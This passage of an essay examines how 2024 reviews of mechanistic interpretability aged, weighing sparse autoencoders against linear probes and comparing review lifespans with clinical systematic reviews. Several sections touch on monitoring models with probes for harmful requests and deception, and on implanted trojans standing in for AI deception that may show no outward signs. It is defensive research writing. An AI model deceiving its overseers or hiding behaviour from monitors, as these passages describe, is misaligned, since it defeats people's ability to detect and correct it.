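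They were less thorough about sparse autoencoders. They warned that reconstructions are imperfect, that autoencoders may miss rare concepts, and that latents may reflect patterns in the autoencoder's training text that the model never uses. But they cited the paper on feature absorption only as one of four sources for a sentence about imperfect reconstruction. A newcomer would not learn from this citation that a latent labelled "starts with S" can stay off for a word like "short". They also reported that recent studies found the latents of different models to be highly similar, but didn't mention Paulo and Belrose's January 2025 finding that two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B with different random seeds shared only 30% of their latents.

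The omission of the 2025 tests matters most for the review's practical advice. Rai and colleagues describe two ways to check whether a model represents a known concept. A researcher can test for it directly, for example with a probe, or use a method such as a sparse autoencoder to list all the features in the activations, as in an open-ended study, and see whether the concept is among them. The tests of early 2025 compared roughly these two approaches, and the probe usually did better.

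Rai and colleagues had complained that most studies in the field showed practical applications only on toy tasks, "lacking rigorous comparisons against alternative methods or baselines". A reader of the revised review would therefore have learned that comparisons were lacking, but not that several teams had since made them.

### New reviews in place of updates

Most of the later evidence went into new reviews, and some of the same people wrote them. Daking Rai and Ziyu Yao, who were corresponding authors on the 2024 review, both worked on *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, March 2025). Yao also contributed to Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey of the whole field.

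*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025) combined the views of 29 researchers, including Nanda and Anthropic's Jack Lindsey. Two later surveys have narrower subjects. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers ways of using interpretability to improve models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers the theory of superposition and the methods for recovering features from it.

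| Review | Date of text | How it presents sparse autoencoders | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rai and colleagues, revised | January 2025 or later | "A dominant approach" for open-ended study | Turn a model's computations into algorithms people can understand |
| Sharkey and colleagues | January 2025 | One way to divide a network into parts | Predict and control what models do |
| Shu and colleagues | March 2025 | "A particularly promising method" | Explain and steer models |
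| Zhang and colleagues | April 2026 | "A principled method" for separating features | Improve models by changing their internals |
| Shi and colleagues | September 2026 | Part of one of four families of methods | Judge how strong the evidence for a feature is |
| Barez and colleagues | 2026 | One method among many, with known failure modes | Find out whether understanding models makes them safer |

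Some later reviews are less critical than earlier ones. In a text dated more than a year after DeepMind deprioritised sparse autoencoders, Zhang and colleagues still introduce them as a microscope that separates polysemantic activations into monosemantic features, and treat superposition as the established reason why neurons are polysemantic. Much the same account was available in 2024. Sharkey and colleagues were more cautious in January 2025, before most of the practical tests. They judged that current methods for breaking a network into parts "lack solid theoretical foundations".

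A survey's purpose probably explains some of this. Zhang and colleagues collected more than 200 papers on using interpretability to make models safer, more capable or more efficient. Researchers are more likely to publish an application that worked than one that didn't, so such a collection tends to make the tools look good.

In March 2025, the month of DeepMind's announcement, Shu and colleagues still called sparse autoencoders valuable tools. Their abstract named implementation and scaling as the remaining challenges. It did not include the question of whether the method beats simpler ones, although AxBench and the MIT study were already out. Both were very recent, and a long survey takes months to write. Some of the survey's content has dated less than its emphasis. Shi and colleagues, who are much more sceptical, still refer readers to it for a detailed catalogue of autoencoder designs.

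An October 2026 survey of the same method, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, has a different emphasis. Its subtitle calls it a critical survey of "recoverability, interpretability, and utility", and it cites the MIT study. Separating these three properties is helpful because an autoencoder can do well on one and badly on another, as Heap and colleagues' readable latents from random networks suggest.

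Barez and colleagues devote a section to the failures of sparse autoencoders. It covers latents that never fire, duplicate latents, absorption, splitting, differences between random seeds, and theoretical doubts about whether the method can identify a model's features at all. It ends with practical recommendations. They also compare the method with methods that use labels and with older ways of extracting features, such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. A newcomer who starts with this survey learns about the method, its known faults and the alternatives in the same chapter.

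### Grading the evidence instead of the method

Bereska and Gavves rated sparse autoencoders "Comprehensive" in their table of methods, based on what the method aims to do. Shi and colleagues instead grade each result, and a latent with a convincing label gets no higher a grade for having come from a sparse autoencoder. Their scale has six levels, from evidence that a feature is present in the activations to an explanation of how the network computes with it. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom of the scale, while a claim near the top requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour.

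Shi and colleagues apply the same scale to four families of methods:

- probes and averages based on labelled examples;
- dictionaries learned without labels, which include sparse autoencoders;
- replacements for part of a model's computation, such as transcoders;
- methods that break down the trained weights instead of the activations.

They also published their search terms and selection criteria, and included negative results by the same standards as positive ones. These steps protect against a one-sided account better than the general warnings in the 2024 reviews do. Their chapter on failures discusses how far the negative results generalize, which matters because most of the tests of early 2025 started from concepts people had already chosen.

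Bereska and Gavves were also more exact about superposition. In their 2024 review, they defined it as representing more features than there are neurons, through overlapping combinations of neurons, and noted that neurons can be polysemantic without it. For example, a layer might have two neurons and two features, with the features in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, but both neurons respond to both features.

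Shi and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by defining superposition without reference to neurons. The features' directions have to overlap, and a single decoder of a stated type has to be able to read every feature back with an acceptable error. The type of decoder can make a large difference. Suppose two features share one dimension, with values f₁ and f₂ that are usually zero and never negative, and the network stores

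h = f₁ − f₂

If only the first feature is active, h is positive, and a ReLU returns exactly f₁. If only the second is active, h is negative, and the ReLU correctly returns 0. Mistakes occur only when both are active, which almost never happens if the features are rare and independent. A linear decoder can only multiply h by a constant and add another. If both features have variance v, then h has variance 2v, and the share of f₁'s variance that the best linear decoder explains is

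v² / (v × 2v) = 1/2

A readout with a ReLU can recover two features from one dimension, but a linear readout recovers only half of the variation in each. At larger scales, a layer's width must grow almost as k² for one linear map to recover any combination of k active features, but only roughly as k for a method that searches for the sparsest explanation. For 20 active features, those widths are about 400 and 20, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

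This shows that the number of features a layer holds depends, even in theory, on how the features will be read and how much error is acceptable. A newcomer could not have learned that from the 2024 definition. None of this proves that large language models use superposition.

### Transcoders, probes and the goal of the field

Transcoders gained the most space. Barez and colleagues have separate sections on transcoders, cross-layer transcoders and circuits found with replacement models, as well as a comparison with sparse autoencoders. They also discuss networks designed from the start to be easier to interpret, such as OpenAI's models with mostly zero weights, which did not exist when the 2024 reviews came out.

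Probes did well in the 2025 comparisons, but the newer reviews still include the old criticisms of them. Sharkey and colleagues warned that probes need carefully chosen data and detect correlations, which may have no causal role. Barez and colleagues discuss when probing is appropriate and how to check that a probe hasn't simply learned to do the task itself. These criticisms are compatible with the test results, because a probe can detect harmful requests very well and still reveal little about how the model decides whether to refuse them.

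Sharkey and colleagues also explained why probes can't replace methods that look for unknown features. They distinguished between studying a network's parts to find out what they do and searching the network for a concept people already have. Some image classifiers recognise certain fish partly by the fingers of the people holding them, because the training photographs showed anglers with their catch. Someone who looked only for fins and scales would have missed this. A small transformer trained to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) used a method based on Fourier transforms, which its researchers understood only afterwards.

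The field's stated goal also changed. Bereska and Gavves had wanted a complete specification of a network's computation. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs is almost as ambitious as reverse engineering, but the other practical goals allow for partial success. A method that reliably catches one dangerous kind of behaviour would count, even if most of the network remained unexplained.

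Barez and colleagues don't give the field a single goal. They describe six research orientations:

- pragmatic, which tests methods on proxy tasks related to safety, as Nanda's team at DeepMind recommended;
- ambitious, which aims for complete understanding of a model's mechanisms;
- developmental, which studies how models learn;
- interpretability across time, which looks for the causes of a model's behaviour;
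- introspective, which asks models to interpret themselves;
- automated, which uses AI systems to carry out the research on a larger scale.

They compare the trade-offs and offer a framework for choosing between them. This is more useful to a newcomer than a single recommended programme, because a method that fails at one of these goals may still serve another. For example, sparse autoencoders are a poor basis for a complete list of features, but Peng and colleagues got good results using them to generate hypotheses about headlines.

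Barez and colleagues also treat the field's value as an open question. They mainly ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and they say it is unclear whether current methods can deal with failures that behavioural testing would miss. The risks they discuss include false confidence from partial understanding and neglect of other safety work, both of which Bereska and Gavves had raised in 2024.

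In their overview of methods, Barez and colleagues use one colour for formally published sources and another for work that has not been peer reviewed. This is a useful warning in a field where much of the important work first appears on company websites and blogs, but it doesn't separate good evidence from bad. Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* and its circuit-tracing papers on its own website, and DeepMind announced its disappointing results in a blog post. A newcomer who read only journal and conference papers would have missed some of the best reasons for both enthusiasm and doubt about sparse autoencoders.

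### Peer review and misleading dates

Peer review did little to delay these reviews, because their authors posted them online first. Bereska and Gavves's review was available from April 2024, before it appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The same journal published Sharkey and colleagues' review in September 2025, about eight months after they posted it. The MIT study, DeepMind's announcement and Anthropic's attribution graphs all came out in between. A review's publication date is therefore a poor guide to how recent its evidence is, unless its authors say when they last searched the literature.

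Peer reviewers can make authors update a survey's literature search before it is published. For *Toward Living Narrative Reviews*, Fok, Siu and Weld (2025) interviewed 11 authors of computing surveys about writing and updating them. Some recalled that reviewers had asked for a new search because a year had passed since the last one. After a rejection, one author added recent papers unprompted, fearing that the next reviewers would find the survey outdated. Bereska and Gavves's August revision may have had a similar cause, though the dates alone aren't enough to show this. Once a survey is published, nobody can insist on another update.

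### Why authors seldom update a survey

Fok and colleagues invited corresponding authors from 128 surveys published one to three years earlier, and interviewed the 11 who accepted for about an hour each. Seven were doctoral students. None of the 11 named interpretability as their speciality, and all were based in the United States or Canada, so the results may not apply fully to this field. But most researchers would recognise the obstacles they described.

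The participants thought updates would be valuable but saw little reward for making them. Academic credit comes mostly from the original publication. An update also means searching for and screening new papers, often after the original team has disbanded. Authors rarely write down all the judgements they made the first time, such as which research groups they followed or why they left a paper out, so even they may struggle to repeat the process.

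A single new paper can also require changes throughout a survey. If Rai and colleagues had added the MIT study, for instance, they would have had to reconsider their description of sparse autoencoders, their advice on testing for known concepts and their discussion of what the field should do next. One participant said that for this reason he would save up new papers and add them all at once.

Fok and colleagues distinguish between empirical updates, which add results and references; structural updates, which change how the survey is organised; and interpretative updates, which reconsider its conclusions. Participants expected to make few structural changes, because they thought their categories would last for several years. One said he would add a section for a new topic with 20 or more papers, but not for one with only five. By this standard, Bereska and Gavves were right to give transcoders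 a single sentence in 2024. But categories in interpretability did not last as long as the participants expected, and two years later a survey without a section on transcoders would have had an obvious gap.

The 2024 reviews most needed interpretative updates, which one participant described as going back over his own recommendations and checking whether other researchers had since overcome the limitations he had pointed out. Shi and colleagues similarly assess progress across the field on open problems that earlier authors had listed. Rai and colleagues' revision, by contrast, added newer papers but still called sparse autoencoders a dominant approach. That probably described what researchers were doing at the time accurately, but within months it was out of date as guidance for newcomers deciding what to learn.

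Fok and colleagues suggest that AI systems could watch for relevant papers, identify passages affected by new results and recalculate totals. They also suggest tools that help authors record how they search for and choose papers, so that they or others can repeat the process. Participants were willing to leave routine work to AI but doubted that it could judge where a field was heading. The study came out in April 2025, and AI systems have improved so much since then that these doubts may be out of date. Someone would still have to check the result, and the lack of academic credit would remain.

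Promised updates to a survey may also never appear. Zhang and colleagues pledge to keep their survey up to date because the field is moving so fast. But according to an analysis that Fok and colleagues cite, most "living" reviews of COVID-19 research, which were supposed to be updated continually, were never updated after publication.

Many authors have found an easier option. Rai and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both link to collections of papers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where adding a study takes a few minutes and doesn't require changes to anything else. Barez and colleagues provide code notebooks that readers can use to reproduce important results. A newcomer can find the MIT study in a list of papers, but she would have to read it to learn that it changes the advice in the review.

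## Which claims aged, how fast, and what a newcomer would have misjudged

A newcomer could take eight main claims from the 2024 reviews. By the end of January 2025, nine months after the first review came out, other researchers had published evidence against three of them, all about sparse autoencoders. The claims about superposition, linear features and probes have lasted much better.

### The eight claims and their dates

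Bereska and Gavves posted *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* on 22 April 2024 and last revised it on 23 August. In late March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. This was about 11 months after the review's first version and about seven months after its last.

The other intervals in the table are in calendar months. Rai and colleagues' review and Nanda's reading list both date from July 2024, so their intervals are three months shorter than those in the April column. A claim is "overturned" if later evidence contradicts it as the reviewers stated it, and "weakened" if it now needs a qualification that changes the advice.

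| Claim | First evidence against it | Months after April 2024 | Months after August 2024 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models store more features than they have dimensions | None that changes the advice | – | – | Still sound, as a hypothesis |
| 2. Most features are directions | Only exceptions that the claim allows for | – | – | Still sound |
| 3. Sparse autoencoders can uncover a model's own features | Feature absorption, September 2024 | 5 | 1 | Overturned |
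| 4. Sparse autoencoders give a comprehensive picture | Missing rare concepts, May 2024 | 1 | −3 | Overturned |
| 5. A lower reconstruction loss means a more faithful description | Probes on 113 datasets, February 2025 | Not in a 2024 text | Not in a 2024 text | Overturned |
| 6. Probes suit known concepts, sparse autoencoders unknown ones | None that changes the advice | – | – | Still sound |
| 7. Sparse autoencoders are among the most promising tools, and scaling them is critical | AxBench, January 2025 | 9 | 5 | Weakened |
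| 8a. The field should aim for complete reverse engineering | DeepMind's change of goal, December 2025 | 20 | 16 | Weakened |
| 8b. Latents are promising parts for circuits | None that changes the advice | – | – | Still sound |

The April column assumes that each claim was already in the first version, which is uncertain for some of them. Part of claim 7 must have been added later, because it relies on a paper from May.

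Superposition (claim 1) is still a hypothesis for large models, and nothing published since has given newcomers a reason to drop it. But they could easily have thought it was better established than it was. In July 2024, Rai and colleagues wrote that Elhage and colleagues had verified the hypothesis with their toy model, but Elhage and colleagues had been much more cautious about real language models.

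The 2025 tests slightly strengthened the case for linear features (claim 2). Harmful intent seems a complex concept, so Smith and colleagues were surprised at how well a linear probe detected it. The result shows that the information is present in linear form, but it doesn't prove that the model uses the probe's direction.

Claim 3 lasted a month after the August revision. Feature absorption might only have weakened the claim, but absorption also appeared in artificial data that met the conditions of the theory that was the reviewers' main argument. The studies of random seeds and autoencoder sizes followed in January and February 2025, nine and ten months after the review's first version. By March, Smith and colleagues thought it clear that current autoencoders were "far from achieving" a canonical set of the model's true concepts, and they doubted that such a set exists.

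Claim 4 has an interval of −3 months because the evidence came out before the revision. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported that autoencoders tend to miss rare concepts. In August, Bereska and Gavves cited the same paper to show that autoencoders scale, but still rated them "Comprehensive".

Claim 5 has no 2024 date, because Rai and colleagues did not use reconstruction loss to measure faithfulness in their July 2024 version. They recommended asking people to rate their confidence in a feature's label from 0 to 3, or scoring labels automatically. Both methods measure how readable a latent is, which is closer to what the same review calls plausibility. Six months later, in January 2025, Heap and colleagues found readable latents in random networks. Rai and colleagues' revision, which introduced the reconstruction claim, dates from January 2025 or later. The claim therefore stood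 for at most a month before the MIT study of probes gave reason to doubt it, and at most 13 months before Korznikov and colleagues contradicted it directly.

The division of labour in claim 6 goes back to the July version, where Rai and colleagues distinguished "targeted" from "open-ended" feature discovery. It is the most useful practical advice in any of the reviews, and it appeared at least six months before the tests that supported it. The part about unknown concepts has weaker support than the part about probes. Its support comes mainly from the hypotheses about headlines and a few discoveries inside models.

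Claims 7 and 8a are about what to prioritize, so evidence can weaken them more easily than overturn them. The claim that scaling up autoencoders is critical looks worst in hindsight, because larger autoencoders showed more absorption and less agreement between runs. But researchers have continued to find uses for the method, and DeepMind itself released a much bigger collection of autoencoders in December 2025. Leo Gao and others still defend the goal of complete reverse engineering. Anthropic's attribution graphs supported claim 8b, but they used transcoders, which the reviews had mentioned only briefly or not at all.

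### Why there is no single lifespan

How quickly claim 7 aged depends heavily on which event ends the interval. Nanda's warning that people who want to steer a model don't need a sparse autoencoder came three months after the first version of Bereska and Gavves's review and a month before the final version. AxBench came nine months after the first version, the MIT study ten months after, and DeepMind's announcement eleven months after. If the interval ends with the fuller explanation from DeepMind's team in December 2025, it is 20 months.

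A well-informed reader could have known about a problem from the date of the test, but the announcement marks when a leading team acted on it. The two dates are not independent, because Smith and colleagues cited AxBench and the MIT study among their reasons. They also warned against reading too much into any single failure, since nobody yet knew which tasks suited the method. On that view, the claim went out of date gradually over the winter, and any exact date is partly a matter of choice.

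The intervals come from only a handful of reviews, and it would be a mistake to turn them into a rate. Claims 3, 4, 5 and 7 all concern the same method, so they are likely to hold up or go out of date together. These reviews are also of interest because we already know that their advice changed, so an estimate based on them would likely understate how long reviews last.

### How long clinical reviews last

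Medical researchers have measured this on a larger and better-chosen sample. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) covers 100 systematic reviews published between 1995 and 2005, each combining the results of randomised or nearly randomised trials of a drug, device or procedure. The median review included 13 trials and 2,663 patients.

They looked for two kinds of signal that a review needed updating. A quantitative signal was a change in statistical significance, or a change of at least 50% in effect size, for one of the review's main outcomes or for deaths. For example, if a review found that a drug cut the risk of a heart attack by 20%, and new trials halved this estimate to 10%, the review would count as out of date. Qualitative signals included new information about harm and caveats that would affect doctors' decisions.

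In an appendix, Shojania (2007) explained how the team kept the qualitative judgements consistent. They compared the wording of the original review with that of newer reviews, clinical guidelines, major textbooks and "pivotal" trials. A trial was pivotal if it had at least three times as many participants as the largest earlier trial, or if it appeared in one of five leading medical journals.

Some reviews had shown no signal by the time the study ended. Survival analysis can include these by counting a review with no signal after six years, for example, as having lasted at least six years. Using this method, Shojania and colleagues found a median lifespan of 5.5 years (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6). But 23% of the reviews had a signal within two years, 15% within one year and 7% before publication. Reviews of cardiovascular topics went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of the others.

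Reviews seem to go out of date sooner in fields where research moves quickly. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites a median lifespan of just under three years for fields that publish at a high rate. Even so, a 2024 interpretability review that went out of date within a year would have been among the shortest-lived in Shojania and colleagues' sample.

This comparison is rough. The clinical measure works because a systematic review produces a number that new trials can change. Bereska and Gavves produced no such number, so deciding whether their claims are out of date takes more judgement. Shojania's test for pivotal trials also fits poorly. The MIT study might pass on size, since it used 113 datasets where Anthropic's earlier comparison had used one. But DeepMind published its results in a blog post, which a rule based on journals would miss.

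A broad review also has more claims that can go out of date than a clinical review, which usually addresses a much narrower question. If each of eight independent claims had a 15% chance of going out of date within a year, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.85⁸, or about 73%.

How quickly reviews appear to go out of date also depends on whether the count starts at publication or at the end of the literature search. In Shojania and colleagues' sample, 15% of reviews had a signal within a year of publication, but only 4% had one within a year of the end of their search. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* reports a median delay of 8.0 months between the last search and publication across 300 clinical reviews. With that delay, a review whose search ended on 23 August 2024 would have appeared around 23 April 2025, about a month after DeepMind's announcement.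 Bereska and Gavves avoided most of this delay by posting their review online.

### A researcher who wants to detect harmful requests

Suppose that in October 2024 a biologist wants to detect harmful requests to an open chat model before it answers them. She has collected examples of harmful and harmless requests and turns to the reviews to choose a method.

If the newcomer chooses the method the reviews emphasize, she will probably choose a sparse autoencoder, which Nanda covers at length, as do Bereska and Gavves. She trains or downloads one, then uses her labelled examples to find the latents that best separate the two groups.

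No single latent works well enough, so the biologist suspects that the autoencoder has seen too few conversations. Smith and colleagues suspected this too. They trained new autoencoders entirely on chat data, trained existing ones further on it, and tried resetting some latents so that they could learn features specific to chat. All three approaches worked about equally well, and none matched an ordinary linear probe. The biologist could spend months on such experiments without matching the probe, which takes far less work.

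A newcomer who follows the "beginner's roadmap" in Rai and colleagues' review will probably start with a probe. Rai and colleagues tell readers with a particular feature in mind to collect labelled examples, train a probe and check its accuracy on held-out examples. They also mention the logit lens and visualisation as options, but recommend sparse autoencoders only for open-ended searches. The roadmap is in the July 2024 version, so she could have read it in October. The 2025 revision divides the methods the same way, so any version posted in between almost certainly did too.

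The roadmap alone would not have been enough. If a newcomer took her harmful requests from one dataset and her harmless ones from another, as Smith and colleagues did, the two sets may differ in format, as DeepMind's did in their use of questions and closing brackets. A probe can learn these differences and still do very well on held-out examples, because those examples differ in the same way.

Bereska and Gavves supply the missing step by asking for tests on inputs unlike those used to develop a method. A biologist who followed both reviews would have trained a probe on some sources and jailbreaks and tested it on others, which is close to what DeepMind did. She would still have had to work out which tokens to read. Smith and colleagues got the best results by taking the highest values over the whole prompt. Reading only the marker that ends the user's turn worked about as well, perhaps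 because information about the request collects there.

A sparse autoencoder could still have helped her check the data. It doesn't have to be trained on the model she wants to monitor, because the flaws are in the text. Smith and colleagues suggest using a model that already has autoencoders, such as Gemma 2, to look for problems before training a probe on a larger model.

Rai and colleagues could not have known the results of the later tests. They recommended the probe because it suits questions where the researcher already knows what to look for and has examples. Performance on unfamiliar jailbreaks was harder to predict, and the experts at DeepMind predicted it incorrectly. If the biologist had wanted to find out what unexpected hidden behaviour a model might have, she would have had no examples to train a probe on, and the same roadmap would have recommended sparse autoencoders.

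### What a newcomer would have misjudged

A newcomer's easiest mistake was to think that sparse autoencoders were nearly finished. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues were still fixing basic faults, including latents that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens and often have no clear meaning. The mistake was easy to make because researchers had already applied sparse autoencoders to a commercial model and published thousands of readable latents, so the remaining work could look like a matter of scaling up.

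The sparsity penalty in their JumpReLU design allows such latents because it depends only on the average number of active latents. Two latents that each fire on 10% of tokens get the same total penalty as one that fires on 19% and one that fires on 1%. Smith and colleagues added a term based on the square of each frequency. The squares add up to 0.020 for the even pair and 0.036 for the uneven pair, so the uneven pair now gets a larger penalty. This change removed most of the overactive latents and made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

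Average readability scores made autoencoders look better than they were. In an autoencoder with 10,000 latents, 9,000 might be easy to label because each fires on one particular pair of words, while the other 1,000 do nearly all the reconstruction and have no meaning a person can recognize. Ninety per cent of the latents would be readable. But if each readable latent fired on one token in 100,000 and each of the others on one in 20, a token would activate, on average, about 50 unreadable latents and 0.09 readable ones. Smith and colleagues used a similar example to argue that researchers should also report scores weighted by how often each latent fires.

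Newcomers would also have underrated probes. Bereska and Gavves thought linear probes "could suffice in most cases", but they were comparing them with more complex probes, and most of what they wrote about probing concerned its limits. A reader could have concluded that probes were outdated. Smith and colleagues thought that developers could already use linear probes in many ways to monitor the most capable models for unsafe behaviour, and that these monitors would need little compute. They noted that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, had also found that linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than probes built on sparse autoencoders.

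A newcomer who treated reconstruction loss as a measure of faithfulness might have picked the autoencoder with the lowest loss and trusted its labels more. The more serious misjudgment was in choosing a research project. In 2024, designing an autoencoder with a lower loss at the same sparsity looked like an ideal first project, with a clear score to improve and plenty of recent papers to build on. A student who started in late August and took seven months would have finished just as DeepMind advised the field to do much less of this work. Smith and colleagues recommended choosing a known flaw, working out its cause, and testing whether a change fixes it. They also saw value in finding ways to train autoencoders of acceptable quality with much less compute.

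The reviews reflected what many experts believed at the time, so a newcomer who asked an expert instead would often have got the same advice. Nanda's team, for example, had spent much of 2024 on the same kind of work as the newcomers.

### What a careful reader would have got right

A careful reader could have avoided most of these mistakes using the reviews alone. Bereska and Gavves warn about the lack of ground truth and about proxy measures, which is a good reason not to start a project whose only aim is a lower reconstruction loss.

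Bereska and Gavves also anticipated part of DeepMind's later approach. They noted that progress on detecting deception was hard to measure because there was little evidence of it arising by itself in the models of the time. They suggested practising on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that researchers implant in a model. They cautioned that trojans are an imperfect substitute, because a trojan usually changes behaviour as soon as something triggers it, whereas deception may develop gradually and show no outward signs at first. Sixteen months after the review's last revision, Nanda's team mainly recommended working on tasks like this, which stand in for a future problem.

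They also called top-down analysis "a promising yet neglected avenue". Top-down methods start from a concept or behaviour and look for it in the model, instead of building an explanation from small parts. Probes and simple steering vectors fit this description, and both did well in later work. But the suggestion was one paragraph in a chapter on future directions, and a newcomer would have had to notice it among dozens of others.

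Rai and colleagues gave the most direct warning about evidence in the July version of their survey, where they complained that studies of practical uses often failed to compare their method with alternatives. They named Sam Marks and colleagues' work on classifiers as an exception. They also warned that the field was moving so fast that their survey might miss the latest results. A reader who took both points seriously would have looked for comparisons between autoencoders and probes, found few, and tried probes before training an autoencoder.

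### Who still relies on the reviews

In 2026, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner's paper on superposition still sent readers to Bereska and Gavves's 2024 review to learn about mechanistic interpretability. They work in statistics and materials science at the University of California, Berkeley, so they come from outside the field, like many of the readers the reviews were meant to help. The review probably didn't mislead them, because its treatment of their subject, the mathematics of superposition, has aged well. But anyone who follows their reference to learn about methods will find advice from August 2024. The web version of the review still says that sparse autoencoders "aim to find the true, disentangled features" of a model.

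Citations are weak evidence of a review's influence. Researchers often cite a review to introduce a subject without taking its advice, and a student who gives up on an autoencoder project may never publish a paper. The reviews themselves show what a reader could reasonably have concluded, but only newcomers' own accounts could show how many trained a sparse autoencoder when a probe would have been enough.
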